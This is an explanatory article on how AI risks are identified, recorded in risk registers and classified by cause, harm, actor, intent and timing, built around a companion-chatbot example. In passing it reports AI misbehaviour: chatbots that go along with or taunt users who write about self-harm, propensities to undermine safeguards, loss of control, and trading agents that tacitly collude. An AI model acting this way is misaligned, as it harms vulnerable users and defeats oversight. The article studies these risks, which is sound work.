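# How AI risks are identified and classified

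## What it means to identify a risk

Risk identification is the process of finding, recognising and describing risks. In artificial intelligence (AI), those who do this include companies that train models, firms that build products on them, regulators, academic researchers and, less often, the people a product affects. They describe what could go wrong, for whom, and through what chain of events. Estimating how likely each risk is and deciding what to do about it come later.

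Much of the recent literature concerns general-purpose AI, models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Developers of general-purpose AI have only a few years of experience with products whose uses keep changing, whereas engineers in aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents to learn from. These developers also work largely with terms that standards bodies defined for other purposes.

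### Hazard, event, harm and risk

The definition above comes from ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). India adopted this vocabulary unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) bases its review of the field on the same terms. The terms are easier to tell apart with an example, such as teenagers using a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner and invites emotional conversation.

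A *risk source* is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or with others. The chatbot's conversational style is one example. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of relational chatbots and adolescents, treats style as a design mechanism that can change how dependent a user becomes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, links attachment to role-play and memory as well. The user's loneliness is also a risk source, but inspecting the software would not reveal it.

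A *hazard* is one kind of risk source. ISO defines it as a "source of potential harm", which Ziosi and colleagues narrow to a property, condition or state, such as high voltage, that can cause harm if something activates it. In the chatbot, a hazard might be a trained tendency to go along with whatever the user says, which does no damage in most conversations but becomes dangerous when the user says that they want to die.

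An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and the ISO vocabulary includes expected things that fail to happen. If a 15-year-old writes about self-harm during a role-play and the chatbot continues it without showing a crisis message, both the reply and the failure to show the message are events. A *consequence* is an outcome of an event that affects someone's objectives, for better or worse. For example, the chatbot may leave one teenager less lonely and another more isolated. *Harm* covers only damage, whether to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment.

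*Risk* is the possibility of harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues take this sense from safety engineering. ISO's general definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, is broader and includes gains as well as losses. Under it, a company could list losing teenage subscribers as a risk alongside a teenager getting hurt. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so before the conversation about self-harm takes place, there is a risk but no incident.

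Which risks are identified depends on how a hazard is defined. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, safety engineers count something as a hazard if it could cause physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, some kinds of psychological harm. Under the older definition, which excluded psychological harm, a teenager's dependence on a chatbot would not count as a hazard.

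### Why a missed risk stays missed

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages:

1. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk.
2. Identification surfaces risk sources, events, existing controls and consequences.
3. Analysis estimates likelihood and severity.
4. Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigation reduces the risks that fail the comparison.

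The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), synthesises evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the process differently, merging analysis with evaluation and placing governance at the centre of a cycle. The meaning of "assessment" also varies. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) distinguishes identification, which uncovers potential harms, from assessment, which quantifies them. In ISO's scheme, assessment covers identification, analysis and evaluation.

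In all of these schemes, the later stages start from the list of identified risks. Analysts estimate the likelihood of each risk, managers compare the estimates with a threshold, and engineers design safeguards for the risks that exceed it. If nobody lists "teenagers become dependent", nobody estimates that risk or builds a safeguard against it, and the company accepts it without having decided to. ISO states in a note that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, can contain unidentified risk.

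Some controls work even against risks that nobody has identified. For example, a staged release that starts with a small group of users limits most kinds of damage. Risk management is also a repeating process, so monitoring can reveal a missed risk that can then be assessed, though the harm may have begun by then.

The omission can happen even earlier, in planning. A company that defines its product as entertainment for adults may never consider teenage users. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that how to include unintended uses is one of the field's open problems.

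### The chatbot in a risk register

Organisations commonly use a *risk register* to record the risks they find. Ziosi and colleagues say a register should document the scope, assumptions and methods of each search, as well as every change over time, so that an auditor can trace how an entry got there. Bengio and colleagues instead mention priorities, owners and mitigation plans. *Risk Management Process*, guidance from the government of the Australian state of New South Wales, suggests that a register can also include uncertainties.

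Published research provides the evidence for the chatbot's risks. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, reports that some companion systems responded to self-harm with taunts or continued the conversation without properly addressing it. It also reports that some teenagers tried and failed to stop using a companion, slept badly, missed schoolwork and saw their friendships deteriorate. These two risks have overlapping sources, but a careful register would list them separately because the events and controls differ. The product and its controls in the entries below are invented.

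| Line | Mishandled crisis | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Released app, users aged 13 to 17, including those who misstate their age | Same |
| Risk source | Tendency to agree and stay in character; a user already in distress | Relational style, role-play, memory; loneliness or low mood |
| Event | User writes about self-harm; chatbot taunts or carries on | Use grows until the user tries to stop and cannot |
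| Consequence | Self-injury or suicide | Lost sleep, missed schoolwork, withdrawal from friends |
| Existing controls | Keyword filter that triggers a crisis message | Time reminders; a usage report for parents |
| Assumptions | Teenagers express distress in words that the filter recognises | Parents know about the account; less access means less dependence |
| Method of identification | Review of published research | Analysis of Reddit posts; comparison with a taxonomy |

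Entries like these are most likely to fail in their assumptions. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts by parents and by teenagers about companion use and finds that their accounts differ, which casts doubt on a control that relies on parents. The second assumption under dependence is also doubtful. Heavy use often goes with loneliness or unmet emotional needs, and according to the review of youth safety, restricting access may leave those conditions unchanged.

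The controls line has a similar weakness. ISO notes that controls do not always have the effect people assume, and in established industries long operating experience shows which ones fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that such evidence is severely limited for the most advanced AI, which they classify as a lack of scientific consensus. A reader who sees "keyword filter" in a register therefore learns that a filter exists, but little about whether it works. It may also matter who can switch the filter off. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an analysis of chatbot companies by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for codified duties over voluntary commitments.

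Later readers can better judge how far to trust an entry if it records how the risk was identified. The Reddit analysis found 53 topics in seven themes, which is a good yield for a search. But people who post about their chatbot are self-selected, and the number of topics doesn't show how common any of the problems are.

A register differs from the two other kinds of list in this field, taxonomies and repositories. A *risk taxonomy* is a set of defined categories. *What Parents Can See*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, adopts one with five categories for children's use of AI companions: data harvesting and privacy; overtrust; sexual interactions; attachment and manipulation; and dependence and compulsive use. A *risk repository*, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, is a database of risks collected from many sources and coded by category. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman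 and colleagues (2026), notes that the MIT database contains many overlapping entries. Overlap is natural in a collection, but in a register it would leave two people responsible for the same problem, or neither. The terms are not used consistently across the literature. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe a register as "a repository of various risks".

### Two routes to a list

People who need a list of risks can start from risks that others have documented, or they can search openly by asking experts and stakeholders what might go wrong. Most serious efforts probably need both. The *International AI Safety Report* names seven methods of identification:

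- **Risk taxonomies** supply categories to check a product against.
- **Fishbone diagrams**, also called Ishikawa diagrams, work backwards from an event to its possible causes.
- **Threat modelling** maps threats to a system and the vulnerabilities that they could exploit.
- **Bug bounty programmes** reward people who find and report vulnerabilities.
- **Expert consultation** draws on specialists, users and affected communities.
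- **Forecasting** predicts events or trends from past and present data.
- **Scenario planning** develops plausible futures and traces how risks would arise in them.

Taxonomies belong to the first route, and most of the other techniques can serve the second. The boundary between identifying and analysing risks is loose. Bengio and colleagues classify red teaming (deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour) as analysis, but note that open-ended red teaming can explore new risk factors. Techniques from older industries include the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In a HAZOP, a team applies guidewords like "no", "more" and "less" to a design to find deviations from its intended operation, while in an FMEA the team examines how each element could fail.

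*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that threat modelling and taxonomies are the most established methods for identifying risks from general-purpose AI. Both could miss the case of the dependent teenager. Developers mostly describe threat modelling as a way to anticipate misuse, which implies bad intentions, but the teenager is using the product as designed. A taxonomy includes the case only if its makers thought of the category. Koessler and Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues review, recommend taxonomies to reduce blind spots but warn that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

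Open search also has drawbacks. The paper on brainstorming agents notes that organisations often find it infeasible to assemble representative groups of users, regulators and marginalised people. Past incidents help, but incident databases over-represent cases that attracted publicity. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams frequently miss bugs, so finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low.

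### What general-purpose AI changes

Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption fits nuclear plants and spacecraft much better than it fits general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended environments.

A general AI assistant has no fixed use. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say ChatGPT guided him to the decision. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a risk register that covered only companion apps would have left it out. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with such systems through interactions that began as work.

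AI companions also have little history, and few studies have followed their users for long. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem, since a record of past incidents cannot contain them.

The third difficulty is that many harms appear only after another firm has built the model into a product and many people use it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The original model's developer could not have found these added errors by testing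 it, because the fine-tuning introduced them, and the firm that did the fine-tuning might miss them if it relied on benchmarks.

A harm can also be too rare for testers to notice and still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment. A tester who read 1,000 messages at random would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none of them. Yet the 0.07% of weekly users who showed signs consistent with acute crises such as psychosis or mania came to roughly 490,000 people. Testers can find such cases far more easily if they already suspect the problem, but that again depends on somebody having identified it. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, even usage data are unavailable, because nobody can easily track the copies.

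Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Identifying a risk requires weaker evidence than regulating it, because listing a risk in a register means claiming only that the harm is possible. For example, in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. A register should still include this risk and record that finding as an uncertainty.

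### Capabilities and deployment context

The main public record of how leading developers identify risks is their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as help with biological weapons or automate AI research, and on its propensities, such as undermining safeguards. The companies pay less systematic attention to deployment context and to affordances, meaning what the tools, access and configuration around a model make possible. One risk that gets less attention as a result is that a chatbot keeps a lonely 14-year-old awake until three in the morning, which requires no dangerous capability.

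In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100% against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32%. Nine companies monitored only two to four domains of risk. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on processes for finding new domains.

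These scores are weaker evidence about teenagers' safety than they seem, because the companies wrote the frameworks for catastrophic risks and may handle young users' safety in documents that Stelling and colleagues did not score. A narrow scope is also defensible if a company explains it, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left domains out. SaferAI, the scorers' own organisation, had contributed to G42's framework. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, for instance that it be severe and measurable, but do not show how the excluded categories fail to meet them.

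Ziosi and colleagues classify the neglect of context as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that practice lags behind an existing consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already names affordances and context among the sources of risk. In contrast, they conclude that the established methods themselves fall short at finding risks that no existing technique captures.

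## Cause, harm, actor, intent and timing as ways to sort AI risks

People usually classify the risks they identify, and the category affects who reads about a risk and what they do about it. Most schemes sort AI risks by one or more of five dimensions: how the harm comes about, what it damages, who or what acts, whether anyone expected the outcome, and when the risk arises.

A single incident can show how cause, harm, actor, intent and timing differ. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as a worked example in its study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children.

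- *Cause* is the mechanism that produces the harm, and an engineer choosing a fix needs to know it. The school could buy a more accurate detector or have a person check each alert before the police respond. Jiao and colleagues consider the detector's error ordinary and blame the escalation procedure for the severity.
- *Harm* is the damage and the people who suffer it. A victim seeking redress has to show it, and in this case it was a loss of liberty, since the student had no injury. Regulators also rely on harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the EU AI Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.
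- *Actor* is the person, organisation or system whose decision or action gives rise to the risk. A regulator assigning duties needs this to be fairly specific. The detector's maker, the school and the police all acted here, and the label "human" would not distinguish them.
- *Intent* is whether the actor expected the outcome. It helps policymakers decide between deterring people and repairing systems. Penalties for misuse would have done nothing for this student, because nobody misused the detector.
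- *Timing* is the stage at which the risk arises. A developer can look for problems that predate release in testing, but needs monitoring to catch the ones that appear in use.

### The main schemes

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the ways AI can become dangerous by timing and cause. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and this can happen on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently, for instance when it improves itself. The two timings and four causes give eight pathways. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

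Most later schemes use one short list instead of a grid. For years, writers on AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), objected that both categories focus on the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that behaved in unintended ways. They added *structure*, the way a technology changes the incentives and pressures around it. If AI made it easier to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons, governments might feel pressure to strike first, even though the AI worked properly and nobody misused it.

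Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, because its scope narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission therefore does not indicate how serious these risks are.

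*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares this list with several others. Most include some form of misuse or bad actor, but their other items vary a good deal. Judging from the lists, I think one reason is that their items belong to different dimensions. "Malicious use" describes intent, "rogue AIs" describes an actor, and "AI race" describes an earlier cause, so one catastrophe could involve all three.

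Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, try to avoid such overlaps with a decision tree about accountability, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use. The tree starts from the condition that AI has caused harm on the scale of a society. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm is of the type "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the type depends on what its members expected and wanted:

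- They did not expect the technology to have a large impact ("bigger than expected").
- They expected a large impact, but a good one ("worse than expected").
- They knowingly allowed the harm as a side effect of another goal, such as profit ("willful indifference").
- They meant to cause harm, as criminals or as a state ("criminal weaponization" and "state weaponization").

The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, does not assign blame. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Its categories include physical health, financial loss and human-rights violations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten categories from CSET's work and rates each from negligible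 to catastrophic. The initiative had to add psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, which suggests that even a list devoted to harm can omit major kinds.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, applied three of the dimensions to the risks they had collected from published frameworks. They started with Yampolskiy's pathways and changed them when coding the risks became difficult. They replaced "cause" with "actor" because "cause" was too broad and seemed to include intent and timing. An expert then objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since a person who shoots someone is an actor but the gun is not, so they settled on "entity".

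In the final version, *entity* records whether a risk comes from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. *Intent* records whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each variable can also be "other", for descriptions that are ambiguous or cover both options.

| Variable | Share of coded risks | | |
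|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 39% | AI 41% | Other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 34% | Unintentional 35% | Other 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13% | After deployment 62% | Other 25% |

The most common combination was a human acting intentionally after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (15%). These figures come from an earlier version with 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, and the researchers could code 86% of those risks this way. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, so the shares may have changed.

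These percentages describe what people have written about AI risk. They don't show how often anything happens, and a framework that divides misuse into 20 kinds adds more to the human total than one that divides it into two. The averages also hide very large differences between kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | Human | AI | Intentional | Unintentional | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
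| Unfair discrimination | 15% | 70% | 3% | 80% | 61% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 77% | 6% | 73% | 15% | 58% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 15% | 85% | 1% | 88% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 91% | 69% | 15% | 44% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 22% | 12% | 61% | 94% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 70% | 28% | 46% | 83% |

Writers describe discrimination as something an AI system does by accident, and security attacks as something people do on purpose. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source worded it, so a sentence beginning "the model generates" counted as AI-caused, even where the writer probably held the developers responsible. The 70% figure for discrimination risks caused by AI is therefore partly a result of wording, and a regulator who read it as a division of responsibility would underestimate the developers' share.

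### The companion chatbot under each scheme

The schemes above would classify the two lines of the companion chatbot's risk register, the mishandled crisis and the dependence, roughly as follows.

| Scheme | Mishandled crisis | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | By mistake or on purpose, before deployment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident, or structure if competition for attention shaped the design |
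| Critch and Russell | Outside the tree, unless the harm reaches societal scale | At societal scale: bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not a catastrophe; closest to organisational risks | Not a catastrophe; closest to organisational risks or the AI race |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Systemic risk, under human autonomy |
| CSET | Tangible harm to physical health, if the teenager is injured | Largely intangible harm |
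| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, AI or other; intent depends on what the company expected; after deployment |

The first disagreement is about timing. Yampolskiy goes by when a system acquires its dangerous property, and the chatbot learned to agree with its users during training. Slattery and colleagues go by when the risk occurs, which is after deployment, while a teenager is using the product. Both answers are correct, but the first suggests changing the training and the second suggests monitoring conversations. *Astra* (2026), a risk assessment framework, divides timing into development, deployment and usage, which would at least separate a poor choice of age limit at launch from a habit that forms over months. Slattery and colleagues accept that several stages might work better than two.

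Intent is harder to settle. The company wants people to use its app a lot, and it may well expect some to use it compulsively. Under the MIT definition, an expected outcome of pursuing a goal is intentional, so dependence could count as intentional even if everyone at the company regrets it. In everyday speech, "intentional" suggests that somebody wanted the harm, as does Yampolskiy's "on purpose".

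Critch and Russell's tree handles this better because it separates people who wanted harm from people who allowed it. But an outsider often can't tell which branch applies. The same harm from the same chatbot is "bigger than expected" if the company never imagined a large effect on teenagers, but "willful indifference" if its staff had read internal research on compulsive use and changed nothing. The evidence that would settle this is in the company's files, so classifying the harm by accountability may have to wait for a lawsuit, while an engineer can start working on the cause immediately.

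The actor is also disputed. Among published risks of overreliance, 45% are attributed to a human, 22% to an AI system and 33% to another actor or no clear one. For dependence, the human could be the teenager who keeps opening the app or the designer who gave it a memory and an affectionate manner. The remedy looks like education or parental supervision if "human" means the user, but a regulator who had the designer in mind would write rules for the company.

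A single label can leave out much of what happened in an incident. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after developing a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm to the child only as "loss of life", so the death does not appear in their total for psychological harm, although a psychological process led to it. They coded the primary failure as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They noted the missing response to signs of self-harm as a contributing failure but did not count it. The case connects both lines of the register because dependence was the mechanism and a mishandled crisis was part of how it ended.

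### Many agents, or no single event

All the schemes work best when one actor does something at an identifiable time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines cases that don't fit this pattern because the harm emerges from interaction and can't be deduced from the behaviour of any single component. In one scenario, AI agents trade electricity in a smart grid. If many agents copy one another, prices can swing violently even though each agent is doing its job. The agents may also come to keep prices high together without being told to collude.

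The MIT taxonomy would code the price swings as "AI, unintentional, after deployment", the same as a chatbot making up a medical dosage. The code is accurate but of little use to an engineer, who would find no broken agent to repair and might have to change the market's rules instead. Tacit collusion is harder to code. Each agent pursues profit and achieves it through high prices, so one could argue for "intentional" without being able to say whose intention it was.

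Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" fits better, at least if the agents come from many firms and the damage is large enough. They designed their tree partly to identify risks from unanticipated interactions of many AI systems. But the label doesn't help a household that wants compensation for its electricity bill, because it means that no one group is accountable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structure" also fits but has the same drawback. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but says that multi-agent risks may fall into more than one of these classes.

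Harms that build up slowly can be easy to classify as risks but hard to record as incidents. Suppose that a million teenagers each see their friends a little less because of a chatbot, and that none of them ever has a crisis. Bengio and colleagues would class this as a systemic risk to human autonomy, and the MIT repository would class it as overreliance, but there is no event to report as an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its harm scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems how to count harm that one model spreads across many people and how to determine when an incident begins and ends.

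Even one user's history may not contain a distinct harmful event. Jiao and colleagues point out that in a case like the Character.AI one, the relationship as a whole can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A company that classifies conversations message by message could therefore find nothing in any category. Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions, though even a session may be too short to reveal dependence.

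Darius and colleagues distinguish systemic risks that strike suddenly, such as a blackout, from those that erode a society gradually, such as polarisation through social media. None of the five dimensions records this difference in speed. The timing category "after deployment" covers both a blackout in the first minute and a decline over ten years, although an emergency plan is useful only for the blackout.

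### Can categories be exclusive and exhaustive?

Categories are *mutually exclusive* if no risk fits more than one of them, and *exhaustive* if every risk fits at least one. With a set that has both properties, people could add up risks without counting any twice or leaving any out. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether incident taxonomies can have both properties without becoming too coarse to be informative.

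The MIT causal taxonomy is formally exhaustive because it includes the value "other". Adding up the published combinations shows that only about half of the coded risks have a definite value for all three of entity, intent and timing. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, has no "other" and assigns every incident to one of eight combinations. This makes its records look more complete, but someone has to choose an intent even when the news story has no information about it. Critch and Russell's tree covers only societal-scale harms, but it is exhaustive for those because each branch is a question together with its possible answers.

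Categories based on subject matter overlap more. The MIT domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, has one subdomain for people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons and another for AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, those capabilities include weapons development and cyber-offence, and they may cause mass harm "due to malicious human actors" or in other ways. The risk that a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen therefore belongs in both subdomains, because the model's capability is a hazard and the terrorist's use of it is an event in the same causal chain.

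Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, but their coders put each risk only in the most relevant one. In the database, 76% of the risks filed under weapons and cyberattacks are attributed to humans, while 91% of those filed under dangerous capabilities are attributed to AI systems. A policymaker who looks only at the weapons entries will therefore read mostly about criminals and states, and may miss entries about what developers build into their models.

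Allowing several labels per incident avoids having to choose just one. RiskNet permits more than one domain for an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks into five classes by impact, from misuse and crime to catastrophe, and states that one incident often involves several. With multiple labels, however, totals across categories no longer add up to the number of incidents. This hardly matters for a company's risk register, which would probably work better with separate columns for cause, harm, actor, intent and timing than with a single heading. It matters more to a statistician tracking whether a kind of incident is becoming more common.

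Even well-defined categories are of limited use if two people apply them differently. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents, reaching an alpha of 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. Kappa was only 0.58 for judging whether a plausible worst case applied.

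In this sample, people agreed more about what the damage was than about what went wrong. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, which differ in intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports average kappas between human raters of 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. A language model agreed with the humans somewhat more than they agreed with one another, at 0.69 and 0.81, but there were so few pairs of raters that the comparison is only a sanity check.

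The MIT causal taxonomy has no figure for agreement between coders because a single person coded each risk. The contrast between discrimination and security attacks is large enough to hold even if coders disagreed a good deal. The two-point gap between risks attributed to AI (41%) and to humans (39%) is too small to support an argument, since that much disagreement could erase it.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, allows for reasonable disagreement about how to classify an incident and hosts several taxonomies, though none yet covers the whole database. In one of these, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". For example, an annotator who suspects that a company foresaw its users' dependence, but has only a news report as evidence, can record the suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

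## Harm taxonomies for language models and generative AI

Since 2021, researchers, companies and public bodies have written many lists of the harms that language models and other generative AI can cause. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. Developers often use such a list to choose what to test, so its wording affects which problems they find before release.

### From 21 risks to three layers of evaluation

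Many later lists build on work at the AI company DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaked private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and the environment. They gathered the risks from research, civil society reports and the news, added some from their own experience, and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and did not cover models that combine text with images.

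A 2022 version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, kept six areas under slightly different names. Slattery and colleagues chose it as the starting point for the MIT domain taxonomy, partly because other researchers cited it often.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2021 list to images, audio and video. It also changed the meaning of "overreliance", which had referred to users who overestimate a human-like system and use it unsafely. The 2023 paper used the word for people who become "emotionally or materially dependent on the model" and placed it under a new heading, human autonomy and integrity. A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot therefore fits clearly only in the later version.

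The 2023 paper had more influence through its account of how to evaluate a risk once someone has listed it. It distinguishes three layers, which misinformation illustrates well:

- *Capability* evaluation tests the system and its parts in isolation, for instance how often a model gets facts wrong.
- *Human interaction* evaluation studies people using the system, for instance whether they believe the wrong answers.
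- *Systemic impact* evaluation looks at society, the economy and the environment, for instance whether trust in the news media falls.

A model that makes many errors may do little damage if its users check what it tells them, so capability tests can't replace the other two layers of evaluation, which study users and society. But when Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023, they found few that studied either. Three-quarters of all the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video.

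Larger lists now include the 2023 harm areas, but researchers still use the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among data labelers, presents the layers as a current framework.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, covered algorithms of all kinds, including search engines and hiring tools. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found five types of harm:

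- *Representational* harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly returns pictures of Black women.
- *Allocative* harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, such as housing or a job.
- *Quality-of-service* harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, as speech recognition often does.
- *Interpersonal* harms damage relations between people, for example through online harassment.
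- *Social system* harms increase inequality or destabilise society.

Shelby and colleagues consider a list about one kind of model, like the DeepMind list, very useful to a team that works on that model, but less useful to a team whose product combines several models, such as a social media feed. Their own list draws mainly on academic work with a Western outlook, so it may miss harms that affected communities describe in other terms. They also warn that any taxonomy can limit its users' imagination.

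Their terms have stayed in use longer than the list itself. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), for example, uses "quality-of-service disparity" and "unequal allocation" to describe how discrimination appears in an audited system.

### Four later lists

Four lists from 2024 and 2025 differ mainly in where their authors looked for risks.

The Generative AI Profile (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks, including confabulation (false output stated as fact), data privacy and harmful bias. NIST drew on expert and public input for the profile.

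Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) read government and company policies line by line for *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They extracted every risk that a policy specified, merged different wordings of the same risk, and grouped the results from the bottom up.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote the hazard categories for its AILuminate benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems. Version 1.0 has 12 categories, from violent crimes to specialised advice on matters such as health and law.

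*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm, who suffered it, and how it came about. For the last of these it uses 14 *failure modes*, which are ways that a system, its makers or its users caused the harm.

| List | Main source | Number of categories | What a category describes |
|---|---|---|---|
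| NIST Generative AI Profile | Expert and public input | 12 | A risk for an organisation to manage |
| AIR 2024 | 8 government and 16 company policies | 314, in groups of 45, 16 and 4 | Something that a policy restricts or warns about |
| AILuminate | Needs of a benchmark | 12 | A kind of response that a system should not give |
| Li and colleagues | 499 incidents and earlier taxonomies | 41, in 12 groups | Damage to a person, group, institution or the environment |

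The number of categories in a taxonomy is a poor guide to its coverage. Of the 314 categories in AIR 2024, 72 come from combining privacy violations with types of sensitive data, and 60 from combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics. These combinations help people write test questions, but they don't make the list 26 times as broad as NIST's. For instance, NIST's list includes environmental impacts, for which Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match in AIR 2024.

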